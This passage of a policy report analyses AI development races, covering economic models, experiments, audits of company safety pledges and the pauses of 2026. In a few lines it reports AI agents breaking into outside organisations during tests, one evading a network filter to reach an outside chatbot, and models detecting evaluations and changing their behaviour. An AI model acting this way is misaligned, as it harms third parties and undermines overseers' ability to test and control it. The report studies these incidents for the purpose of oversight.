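where κ measures how much a month's head start matters and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With N = 3, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the right-hand side is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%. Under a common rule that binds all three developers, they arrive together and nobody loses ground. The whole reduction in hazard then counts, and the industry should accept another month whenever V is at least r, or 0.25%. A racing developer demands 33 times as much safety in return for a month as the industry would demand for itself.

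An 8.3% cut in cumulative hazard lowers a 75% risk of catastrophe by about two percentage points. Competing developers in the model reject any month's delay that lowers the risk by less than that. Under a common rule, they would accept a month's delay that lowered it by a sixteenth of a percentage point.

The 7.5% in this sum is the lead cost, which disappears when everyone waits. The increase from 0.25% to 0.75% occurs because most of the benefit of one developer's delay goes to its rivals. The calculation leaves out benefits to the general public. The common rule maximises the developers' joint earnings, so even an industry that cared only about money would want to go much more slowly than its members do when they compete.

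### What a common rule achieves

| Situation | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two developers racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Four or five developers racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

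Gan assumes that developers' computing power doubles every six months whatever they do, so by month 69 they would have almost 3,000 times as much as at the start. Even a research share of 0.06%, which looks like a ban, would then be more computing power than a racing developer first used for research. It is still hard to imagine a government imposing such a rule, or investors continuing to pay for the chips. The version that allows at most 12 months' delay is closer to something a legislature might pass, but it leaves the probability of catastrophe at 47%.

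If one developer slows to 0.06% by itself, its two rivals also slow down, but only from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls by 18 percentage points to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction that the common rule achieves. That cut would be valuable, but by the model's formula, the careful developer's chance of winning the prize drops from one in three to about 1%. When the prize is smaller relative to the rest of a developer's value, rivals respond to a modest slowdown by speeding up.

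A promise by all three developers to keep to the slow pace would fail because, as in the prisoner's dilemma, each could gain by speeding up again once the others had slowed down.

Requiring more safety work without limiting speed reduces risk more than one developer's restraint does, but much less than a common rule that also covers speed. If every developer raises its safety share from 5% to 25%, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 53.6%. With a common rule on speed as well, it would fall to 4.1%. The gap arises partly because developers go faster when the danger is lower. In a related calculation, making safety research 25% more productive would cut the risk from 75% to 63% if speed stayed the same. But developers respond by raising their research share from 50% to 61%, so the risk falls only to 66%.

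The White House accord of September 2026 covers controls and audits but not speed, so Gan concludes that it will not slow the race. That conclusion is almost built into the model, in which only a change in the gain from speed can slow developers. The model also does not account for how well the audits work. On these numbers, a mandate that actually raised safety work fivefold would still cut the risk by 21 points, so the lack of a speed limit is a poor reason to reject a mandate.

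Competition raises the probability of catastrophe because developers race for a prize and because the danger each one creates is shared with the others. Removing either cause would lower the probability substantially. If the prize went to a developer at random, regardless of speed, the probability would fall to 12%. If speed were still rewarded but each developer bore the full cost to the industry of the danger it added, the probability would fall to 33%. Liability works in the second way, since it can make a developer pay for more of the harm it causes but doesn't remove the reward for finishing first.

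### Publishing every finding

Developers in this model would also slow to the coordinated pace if they published all their capability findings immediately, because publication would remove both reasons for racing. First, everyone would work from the same knowledge, so a developer that spent more on research would advance its rivals as much as itself and could not get ahead. Second, the danger would come from one shared frontier, and each developer's research would add to all of it. Without publication, the danger is spread over three separate frontiers, and each developer causes only a third of it.

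Gan lists several reasons why real publication falls short of this. Findings may appear after a delay, which gives whoever made them a head start. Developers can keep their best research private. Foreign companies, which the model leaves out, can read what American ones publish. The model also treats only loss of control as a catastrophe, so it doesn't count the harm that criminals or terrorists could do with published findings. The result is best read as an explanation of why secrecy feeds a race, and it only weakly supports publishing everything.

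### How much depends on the 75%

The 75% probability of catastrophe is an assumption taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan repeats the calculation with 25%, which another group of forecasters gave for a takeover by misaligned AI before 2100. Racing developers then accept a month's delay only if it cuts cumulative hazard by at least 1.7%, about seven times the cut the common rule requires. The common rule lowers the probability of catastrophe from 25% to 3.8%, a drop of 21 percentage points, compared with 69 when the starting probability was 75%.

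The prize also matters less in this case, accounting for an average of 44% of the gap between racing and coordination, down from 65%. These are averages because the prize's share depends on whether one removes the prize or the shared danger first. If the risk at full speed is below about 12%, competition for the prize can no longer explain a 50% research share in the model, because developers would go faster than that even without a prize. Surveys of AI researchers have produced median risk estimates of 5% to 10%, but they did not ask about a takeoff at full speed, which should be more dangerous.

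The 8.3% also depends on an assumption that racing developers use 50% of their computing power for capability research. Gan chose the value of κ that produces this share in the model. If actual developers use less because customers need the computing power, the estimate of how much they value a lead is too high. The paper is a single author's preprint, and Gan discloses using Anthropic's Claude for algebra, code and editing. The main results keep the same direction in most of the appendix's checks, but the exact figures are illustrative and should not be written into law.

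### When rivals can watch each other

The developers in that model choose a speed once and cannot react to each other. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two companies can change speed at any time. Safety research and public institutions advance at a steady speed g, which is slower than the companies' top speed of 1. Disaster is possible only when the leading company is ahead of what safety work can handle, and it would permanently end both companies' profits. Each company's profit rises at a rate α with its own progress and falls at a smaller rate β with its rival's progress.

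If both companies race, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β) than if both keep pace with safety. When the danger of racing, expressed as a rate λ, is below this difference, the extra growth is worth the risk to them, and no promise to hold back will last. A company that holds back while its rival races gives up more growth, (1 − g)α, because it also falls behind its rival. If λ is above (1 − g)α, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does, and permanent racing is no longer stable.

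Between the two limits, the outcome depends on what each company expects the other to do. If α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1. At a danger of 0.9, both companies would prefer to keep pace with safety, and they will if each trusts the other to do the same. But in one example with these numbers, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing ends up with about 1.5% less than if it had raced. This is the assurance game again, so what companies say to each other can matter. After Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development in September 2026, the heads of several rival companies voiced support. Such statements are easy to make, but in this middle range they could help companies move from racing to restraint.

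Secrecy makes that harder. Developers use new models internally before they release them, so a company that cheats can build a lead before its rival notices. In the middle range, restraint lasts only if the rival notices soon enough. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowledge of rivals increases the danger, while Fudenberg and Koh find that it helps. The results differ because a team that chooses only once can use the information only to see how much safety it must give up to win, whereas a company that meets its rival repeatedly can use it to catch a cheat and respond. Frontier developers release models every few months, so the repeated game describes them better. Outside audits might therefore slow the race even without a limit on its speed, provided that auditors see unreleased models and rivals learn enough of what they find.

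*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that fear of a shared disaster does not restrain companies, however large the disaster. Kapelko (2026) restates the reasoning in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*. The company that moves first and the one that follows suffer the same expected loss if the AI goes wrong, so the loss does not affect a company's choice between leading and following.

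Suppose two companies are competing to build an AI that is worth $5 billion if it is safe, with 80% going to the leader and 20% to the follower. Leading costs $1 billion, there is a 20% chance of disaster, and a disaster would cost each company $20 billion. On average the leader loses $1.8 billion and the follower loses $3.2 billion. Both would be better off if nobody built the AI, yet each would rather lead than follow, because the leader loses $1.4 billion less. Making the disaster ten times as costly makes both losses far larger but leaves that difference unchanged.

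The two models differ on whether holding back reduces the danger. If the rival is certain to take the same risk, a company that stops gives up its lead and is no safer. If the rival is also frightened and can see that the first company has stopped, it may stop too. Shared fear is therefore a weak restraint on a company that considers its rivals reckless. It is also weak when companies disagree about the danger, because a company that thinks the danger is low will race whatever the others believe. Fudenberg and Koh avoid this problem by assuming that both companies know the danger and can see how far safety work has progressed.

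Risk usually rises with the number of competitors. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total is spread over more companies, more of it goes into speed. Above a certain number of companies, they keep racing even though they expect racing to leave them worse off on average. In Gan's model, each added developer brings its own computing power. If each also brings its own danger, individual developers may do less research as their number grows, but total risk still rises in the cases calculated because there are more developers.

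Merging developers could therefore reduce the danger. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues include consolidation among the policies that can help, though they say it helps only in some environments. A merger would also leave customers with less choice, which is easy to overlook in a model without prices.

### How people behave in a race

These models assume that companies calculate correctly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, studied how people play such a game for money. They recruited 471 people online between June 2024 and July 2025 and analysed the choices of 338 of them. Most of those excluded had run out of time or failed a comprehension test.

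Participants played in pairs, each as a company developing a technology. In every round they chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps. Unsafe also paid more in that round whatever the other player did. The game lasted at least five rounds and could end at any time after that, and whoever had gone furthest won a prize of 100 units, worth £2. The winner then risked losing everything, and the risk grew with the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

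These rules give players a strong incentive to choose Unsafe. A player whose rival always chooses Safe can win the whole prize by choosing Unsafe just once in nine rounds, and the risk of losing everything is only 10% even in the most dangerous group. But if both players in that group choose Unsafe every time, each has a 90% chance of losing everything.

Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that people would choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but the rates were similar, at 56.4% and 55.8% respectively. In the group with a 10% maximum risk, which the researchers added later, the rate was 64.0%. They had also expected people's general willingness to take risks to predict their choices, but it did not.

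The researchers reached the finding in the paper's title through exploratory analysis, looking for patterns after their planned tests had failed. The clearest pattern was that participants imitated their rivals. In one of the simpler statistical models, the odds that a participant chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had chosen Unsafe in the previous round. The evidence that falling behind led participants to choose Unsafe is much weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, those who were further behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this was statistically significant in one version of the full model (p = 0.048) and not in another (p = 0.113). When the participant had just chosen Unsafe and the rival Safe, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction.

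The experiment therefore gives some support to the idea that carelessness spreads between competitors, but little to the idea that laggards cause it. It can't show that competition makes people careless in the first place, because every participant had a rival. An Unsafe choice reduced the other player's earnings in that round and made them less likely to win, but it didn't hurt anyone outside the pair. Executives with billions of dollars and their company's reputation at stake may behave differently from people playing for £2. Han received funding from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI.

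AI experts also consider racing a serious danger. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks. The survey used the Delphi method, in which participants see each other's anonymous answers and reasons and can revise their own over several rounds. "Competitive dynamics", in which companies or states rush out unsafe systems to gain an advantage, scored 3.49 out of 5 for severity, tied with dangerous capabilities for the highest score.

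The experts gave competitive dynamics a 16.6% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if companies and governments carried on as they were. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. With practical countermeasures, the chance fell to between 5% and 10%. For five other risks, including AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks, it stayed above 10% even with countermeasures.

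Saeri and colleagues stress that these percentages summarise opinions, and $100 billion is a low threshold compared with a million deaths. The ranking is more informative, and suggests that the panel thought racing was as harmful as almost anything on the list but easier to address than several items ranked near it.

### What holds developers back, and what slowing costs

Reputation can weaken a race, though Fernández Domingos and Han list it among the factors their game leaves out. A company that wins by cutting corners and then has a public accident may lose its new customers and the goodwill of legislators. In the opening table, this risk makes skipping the measure less attractive, and if the effect is large enough, it turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. Reputation restrains companies less during internal testing, where accidents may never become public.

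Customers also restrain developers by using up computing power. Gan's model leaves income from customers out of the developers' payoffs, so they lose nothing by neglecting customers to win the prize. When safety takes 25% of computing power, the racing developers put the other 75% into capability research and leave customers with none. A company that depends on monthly fees and usage charges could not do that for long, so the model probably exaggerates how far developers would go. But customers also pay for the newest and best AI model, so their demand gives developers a reason to stay ahead even as it limits how much computing power they can put into the race at any moment.

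Slowing down also has drawbacks, some of which affect the public. Customers wait longer for better models and for what those models would help them do. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits. A limit on research could have that effect if it kept newcomers from catching up.

Delaying new models can even increase the danger, because a model already in use can cause harm every month and a slower developer spends more months at each level of capability. In Gan's baseline, an extra month cuts cumulative hazard by 10.8% because safety knowledge has more time to build up, but adds 2.6% through longer exposure. If safety research produced nothing, only the 2.6% increase would remain, and neither competing developers nor regulators setting a common rule would have any reason to slow development. A rule that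 delays new models is therefore worthwhile only if safety research continues during the delay, with enough staff and computing power to use the extra months.

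## What companies promised and what they did

Frontier developers have made public safety promises since 2023, and several groups of researchers have checked how well the companies kept them. If the reasoning above is right, companies are likely to keep promises that are cheap, easy for outsiders to see or useful in selling a model, and to lag on measures that are expensive or that outsiders can't see.

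### The White House commitments of 2023

Seven companies made eight commitments to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple joined them in July 2024. The companies promised to red-team their models, secure model weights, share information, report publicly, reward outsiders who report flaws, mark AI-generated sound and images, study risks to society and work on problems such as climate change.

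The wording of the commitments gave companies a lot of discretion. The July version covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, and the September version covered only models more powerful than the signatory's own best, so neither applied to models that companies were already selling. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and the White House set up no system for monitoring the others.

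*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a passage of the original text. It drew its evidence from what the 16 companies had themselves published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues.

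OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%. Meta scored 67% and Apple 13%, and the average across all companies was 53%. The scores for individual commitments varied even more. The table gives the average for all 16 signatories and an average, calculated from the same data, for the four frontier developers among them: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

| Commitment | All 16 companies | Four frontier developers | Companies scoring zero |
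|---|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated sound and images | 92% | 100% | 1 |
| Public reporting | 64% | 82% | 0 |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | 75% | 0 |
| Information sharing | 53% | 88% | 0 |
| Red-teaming | 35% | 83% | 6 |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% | 50% | 5 |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 34% | 75% | 8 |
| Weight security | 23% | 42% | 10 |

The score for marking AI content is high partly because half of the companies made no models that produce sound or images and automatically received full marks. The other half averaged 84%, which is still the best result for any commitment.

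Public reporting is a better test of the prediction because it compares the same companies on the same kind of document. All 16 companies described what their models could do, which a company selling a model would do anyway, but only five published the results of safety evaluations.

Some results don't fit the prediction. Rewards for reporting flaws cost little and must be publicized to work, yet half of the companies scored zero on them. Work on climate change or education makes good publicity, but it scored no better than red-teaming. One reason is that the White House gave nearly the same list of commitments to very different businesses, some of which hardly develop models. The gap between the two averages for red-teaming probably reflects this. A frontier developer needs to find problems with its model before customers do, while a company that mainly builds on other firms' models has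 less reason to test them. Even so, only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming covered every risk on the White House's list.

Weight security comes last in both columns. (The study's abstract gives an average of 17%, but its scores for individual companies average 23%.) The low score mainly reflects how little the public can check, because the researchers gave no credit for security that a company kept secret. Actual protection is probably stronger than these scores indicate, since developers have a strong commercial reason to stop thieves. Describing defences in detail helps attackers, but some disclosure is possible, since at least one company publicly met each of the three indicators for weight security.

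The study also can't show that signing changed what companies did, because it has no scores for companies that never signed and none from before July 2023. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the eight that joined in September averaged 45%, a gap the researchers tentatively attribute to the first group's existing business practices. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier AI safety, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other signatories. Companies that already cared about safety, or had more to gain from appearing to, may have been quicker to sign and to join the forum.

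### Safety frameworks after Seoul

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which centred on developing a framework for managing severe risks. The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, the French developer Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu, now called Z.ai. Outsiders can easily check whether a company has published a framework. Two years later, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found frameworks from all five leading American developers but none from Mistral or Z.ai.

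A frontier safety framework consists mainly of if-then rules. The company names a dangerous capability, such as helping a novice make a pathogen, and chooses a test result that would indicate a model has it. It then specifies the safeguards that must be in place once a model reaches that result. If the safeguards aren't ready, the company should stop developing or releasing the model until they are. A complete framework would also state the probability and severity of harm the company is willing to accept, and who decides.

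*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 published frameworks with this ideal. The researchers worked at SaferAI, an AI risk management non-profit, and drew their 65 weighted criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest at 34% and Cohere's scored lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%.

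Those industries have had decades to develop their methods, so low scores in a new field are unsurprising. But a company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Most frameworks therefore lack practices that a competitor has already put in writing.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score with every company's best practices |
|---|---|---|
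| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | 39% |

The gap is widest for governance, which requires the least new science. A company could immediately appoint an executive responsible for risk, yet the median score on this measure was zero. Seven of the 12 companies also scored zero on internal audit. A risk officer with real authority could delay a launch, which could cost far more than the officer's salary. The salary can't explain the low scores, because it is almost nothing compared with the cost of training a model.

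The frameworks also leave companies wide discretion. Many use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for decisions as important as pausing development. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and thresholds often depend on undefined words such as "severe". Several companies measure their risk relative to their competitors', so they could all lower their standards together without breaking a promise. Companies can also rewrite their frameworks, as Anthropic did when it withdrew its pledge to pause. Stelling and colleagues found that some revisions weakened commitments without a clear justification.

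Their scores show whether a commitment appears in a framework, but are weak evidence of how good it is or whether the company follows it. A careful company with a sparse framework would score badly. This limitation matters less for judging promises than it did for weight security, because the framework is the promise. Competitors and customers have little reason to rely on a promise if nobody can tell from the text when a company has broken it.

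### A voluntary federal review

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to show their most advanced models to the government before release. Agencies would have access to "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days before a wider launch, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026). Crowell's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026) recounts that Trump had planned to sign a similar order on 21 May but pulled back, fearing it would harm American competitiveness. Mitchell's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (2026) reports that the signed order requires no licence or permit for new models.

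The review extended an existing practice. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body, already had voluntary agreements to test major developers' models for cyber, biological and chemical risks before release. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) traces this testing to the Biden administration.

A month of government access may be only a small burden for a developer that is still running its own tests. If a finished model has to wait, the developer also loses ground to its rivals unless they take part too. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* suggests that participation may become an industry norm. But Taft notes that the benchmarking process is classified, which makes it hard for the public, or a rival considering joining, to check how thorough a review was.

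A developer may also take part in the voluntary framework because it fears what the government could do otherwise. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to order the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its public release, according to the Future of Life Institute. Other developers could reasonably conclude that it was safer to show officials a model before release. Their cooperation would then be weak evidence of what companies do without compulsion. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) adds that the framework could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight.

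### Grades by measure in 2026

The institute published its index in July 2026, using evidence up to 3 June, so the index contains almost nothing about how the new review worked. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The table shows the grades for the five leading American developers.

| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
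| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D+ | D |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | D+ | F |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- | D |
| Current harms | B- | C | C | D- | F |
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D- |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |
| Overall | C+ | C | C | D+ | F |

Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a D- overall, while DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The three leading companies did best on information sharing and worst on existential safety, which covers their plans for controlling AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. This fits the prediction, since publishing a document is easier than solving an open research problem. But the choice of indicators partly reflects the institute's campaigning. A company's grade for information sharing partly depends on whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it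 is safe, and whether it answered the institute's survey. The grades for safety frameworks use indicators and evidence from SaferAI, so they are not independent confirmation of SaferAI's low scores.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the index as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a lasting alternative. Much of that argument rests on companies having weakened their promises to pause. The institute's evidence on individual measures is more useful here than its grades because it shows which form of each measure companies choose.

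External testing is one example. OpenAI had five outside organisations, including American and British government bodies, test GPT-5.5, a predecessor of GPT-6 Astra. It gave some testers versions that refused fewer requests, which makes dangerous abilities easier to find. But no tester had continuous access for more than three weeks, and testers needed OpenAI's approval to publish results from before the release. Many OpenAI employees had also begun using the model before the testers finished. Google DeepMind gave testers a similar amount of time and published its own summaries of their findings. Anthropic named only the UK AI Security Institute as an outside tester of Claude Opus 4.7. xAI specified no outside testing in its documents for Grok 4.1, and Z.ai told the institute that it had commissioned none.

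A company can ask outsiders to review its safety evaluations as well as test its model. The institute found no sign that any of the nine companies had asked for such a review of its flagship model's evaluations. A reviewer would need to see the company's data and logs, and might conclude that the company had misread its results. OpenAI's agreements of November 2026, described earlier, go further than anything in the index because they let assessors work inside the company.

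Companies also fall short on human uplift trials, which compare how well people perform a dangerous task with and without an AI model. These trials indicate more directly than a written exam whether the model would help an attacker, but they require time and skilled participants. Anthropic had run them for Claude Opus 4.6 but not for its successor, Opus 4.7, and no company reported one for its flagship model in the index.

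Incident reporting shows that money is often not the main obstacle. Between February 2024 and February 2026, OpenAI published nine reports on criminals, propagandists and other malicious users it had caught. When the institute asked about reporting serious incidents to governments, OpenAI said it had no written requirement to notify any external body. Both kinds of report take staff time, but publicizing caught users makes a developer look vigilant, while reporting a serious incident can make it look careless. The Hugging Face break-in happened in July, about six weeks after the institute stopped collecting evidence.

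Anthropic had written procedures for reporting incidents, but it had designed them to comply with laws in California and the European Union. Google DeepMind said only that it would "aim" to tell authorities about a model that posed a serious unmitigated risk to the public. The institute found no commitment from xAI. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had also agreed through the Frontier Model Forum to share information with one another about threats and vulnerabilities. In February 2026 the forum announced that its members had done so successfully, but it did not say which companies had shared what, so outsiders cannot verify the claim.

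Whistleblower policies are also easy to write but can be hard to honour. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs. The reviewers considered Meta's policy reasonable on paper but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways.

Some developers published no results from tests for dangerous capabilities. DeepSeek released V4, Alibaba released Qwen 3.5 Max and Mistral released Mistral Large 3 without mentioning biological or cyber risk evaluations. Z.ai published a score of 43.2% for GLM-5 on a test of finding flaws in real software, but as a benchmark result and not as part of a risk assessment. A developer can use the same result to advertise a model or to warn people about it, and will usually choose to advertise unless it is required to do both.

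Chinese companies often follow draft rules and government standards instead of making public promises of their own. Missing documents may therefore be weaker evidence against DeepSeek or Alibaba than against Mistral, which signed the Seoul commitments. The index also depends heavily on what companies choose to disclose. Only five of the nine answered the survey, and the institute left out weight security because companies so rarely publish anything about it, so the best evidence on that subject still dates from 2024.

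Even a fully published test result can mislead. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* notes that recent models can detect when they are being evaluated and change their behaviour. Outside testers can look for this if they have good access to the model, which people reading a company's safety report don't have.

### From promises to laws

Defenders of voluntary commitments can point out that companies wrote the frameworks before any law required them to, and that the European Union's code of practice and California's SB 53 now build on them. Voluntary promises let companies try different approaches when nobody knew which would work, and legislators could then choose from rules that developers had already tested on real models. The 54% score in SaferAI's comparison supports this argument, because a legislator can show that each practice it includes is feasible for at least one developer.

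The defence is right about the format of the frameworks but weaker on their content. Governments also deserve some credit, since the Seoul summit helped make the frameworks an industry practice. A law that only requires a company to follow its own framework is vague wherever the framework is. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its framework, but Stelling and colleagues point out that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation. Such a fine also gives companies a reason to promise less, because a precise threshold is easier to violate than a vague one. A law can avoid this by setting minimum content for every framework.

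Laws seem to have improved voluntary practice as well. The institute observed that the five American developers published fuller frameworks as compliance deadlines approached in the United States and Europe. The timing makes it harder to credit the improvement to voluntary effort alone, though it doesn't prove that the deadlines caused it.

Legislators have also had few voluntary practices to copy where outside scrutiny would be most intrusive. Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, even though the institute found no company that had commissioned an independent review of its flagship model's safety evaluations.

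## Voluntary pauses, delays and withheld models

A developer that slows down loses mainly its lead, so pauses are the hardest test of what companies will do without a law. Several companies faced that test in 2026.

Developers have slowed down by withholding finished models from customers or by stopping training. Withholding a model costs a company sales, but its own researchers can go on using the model. Stopping training also delays the next model. Elon Musk, whose company makes the Grok models, thought that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding a model protects people whom a customer might harm with it, but does little to protect a third party like Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents attacked during a test.

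### Promises to pause

A conditional pause pledge is a company's promise to stop if a safeguard required by the if-then rules of its safety framework isn't ready. Suppose a company promises to protect a model's weights from foreign intelligence services once the model can break into well-protected systems by itself. If a model reaches that capability in March and the security work will take until June, the company stops until June.

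A company's promise to withhold a dangerous model is easy to keep until a model crosses the risk threshold. The company must then set aside its best model yet, probably while its rivals are close to building something similar. It also runs the test for whether a model has crossed the threshold, judges whether the safeguards are adequate, and can rewrite the promise.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's frontier safety framework, included a pledge to pause development, but Anthropic dropped it in a new version that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A company with a long lead can pause without falling behind. When several companies are level, none has a significant lead, so a promise to pause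 only with such a lead would bind none of them. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a narrow gap also forces the leader to cut safety most.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) makes the general case for staying near the front, arguing that a careful company can lead others to improve, an effect he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits say they chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few recruits have done so. This is plausible for practices that appeal to job candidates, but a company that copies a long pause also has to bear the resulting losses.

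Amodei admits that leading also accelerates the whole field, and that a company can influence its rivals to some extent without leading. Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* uses the second admission to argue against racing to stay ahead, because Anthropic has less need to keep up with its rivals if it can influence them from second place.

*Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the software blog Tech Trenches, objected to making restraint depend on rivals at all. It called Anthropic's offer to slow down if every rival did so "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will". Amodei still says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That promise has no threshold or test, and Mowshowitz finds no explanation of how the company would know it was time to stop.

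OpenAI and Google DeepMind have similar exceptions. In its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risk had changed, to announce the adjustment and to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Google DeepMind wrote in its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. OpenAI's exception is the easiest to check, because outsiders can see a rival's release but can only estimate how far ahead a company is.

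### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI came close to carrying out a conditional pause in August. It could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached OpenAI's Critical level of hacking ability, and it paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). After the Hugging Face break-in, it also suspended for two weeks some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. It held back its largest planned run until 28 August and began releasing Astra six days later.

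On 31 August, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic had disclosed a month earlier that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests.

OpenAI's September pause was broader. The Press Trust of India traced it to an agent that bypassed a network filter during training and queried an outside chatbot, while the Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which agents probed US government websites. On 22 September, two days into the pause, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic had presumably planned the launch beforehand, but one company's pause does not stop its rivals from releasing models.

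Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September that the company had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. He also implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar et al., 2026) quotes Meta's view that delaying a release "even by a month" could cause the United States to lose its lead. Meta appears to accept delays when it can choose how long they last.

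| Developer and period | What it stopped | Trigger | What continued | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August, about two weeks | Some reinforcement learning; Astra work without stricter controls | Hugging Face break-in; possible Critical hacking ability | Preparations to release Astra | Research time |
| Anthropic, August, several weeks | External cyber evaluations; riskier training environments | Followed break-ins during its own tests | Sale of existing models | Research time |
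| Meta, disclosed in September | Release of a Muse model | Safety and security concerns | Other development | Later sales |
| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | An agent that evaded network controls | Work on less capable models | Research time |
| OpenAI, announced 28 September | October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Unauthorised behaviour in internal tests | Sale of GPT-6 Astra | Sales of a model it had paid to train |
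| Anthropic, November to January or later | Pretraining of its next model | No incident, according to the company | Smaller research projects; product releases | At least six weeks of its lead |
| Anthropic, autumn | General release of some newer models | Filters against misuse that needed improvement | Sale of existing models | Sales |

### Anthropic's six weeks

In November 2026 Amodei revealed that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, to protect the weights better and improve the model's alignment. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a language model, when it learns its general abilities from a huge body of data. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" when American frontier companies are rarely more than a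 few months apart. Six weeks would be nearly half of a three-month lead.

The actual loss is probably smaller, because Anthropic continued its smaller research projects. Amodei expects these to make up for only some of the delay, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). The company also released two new models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November.

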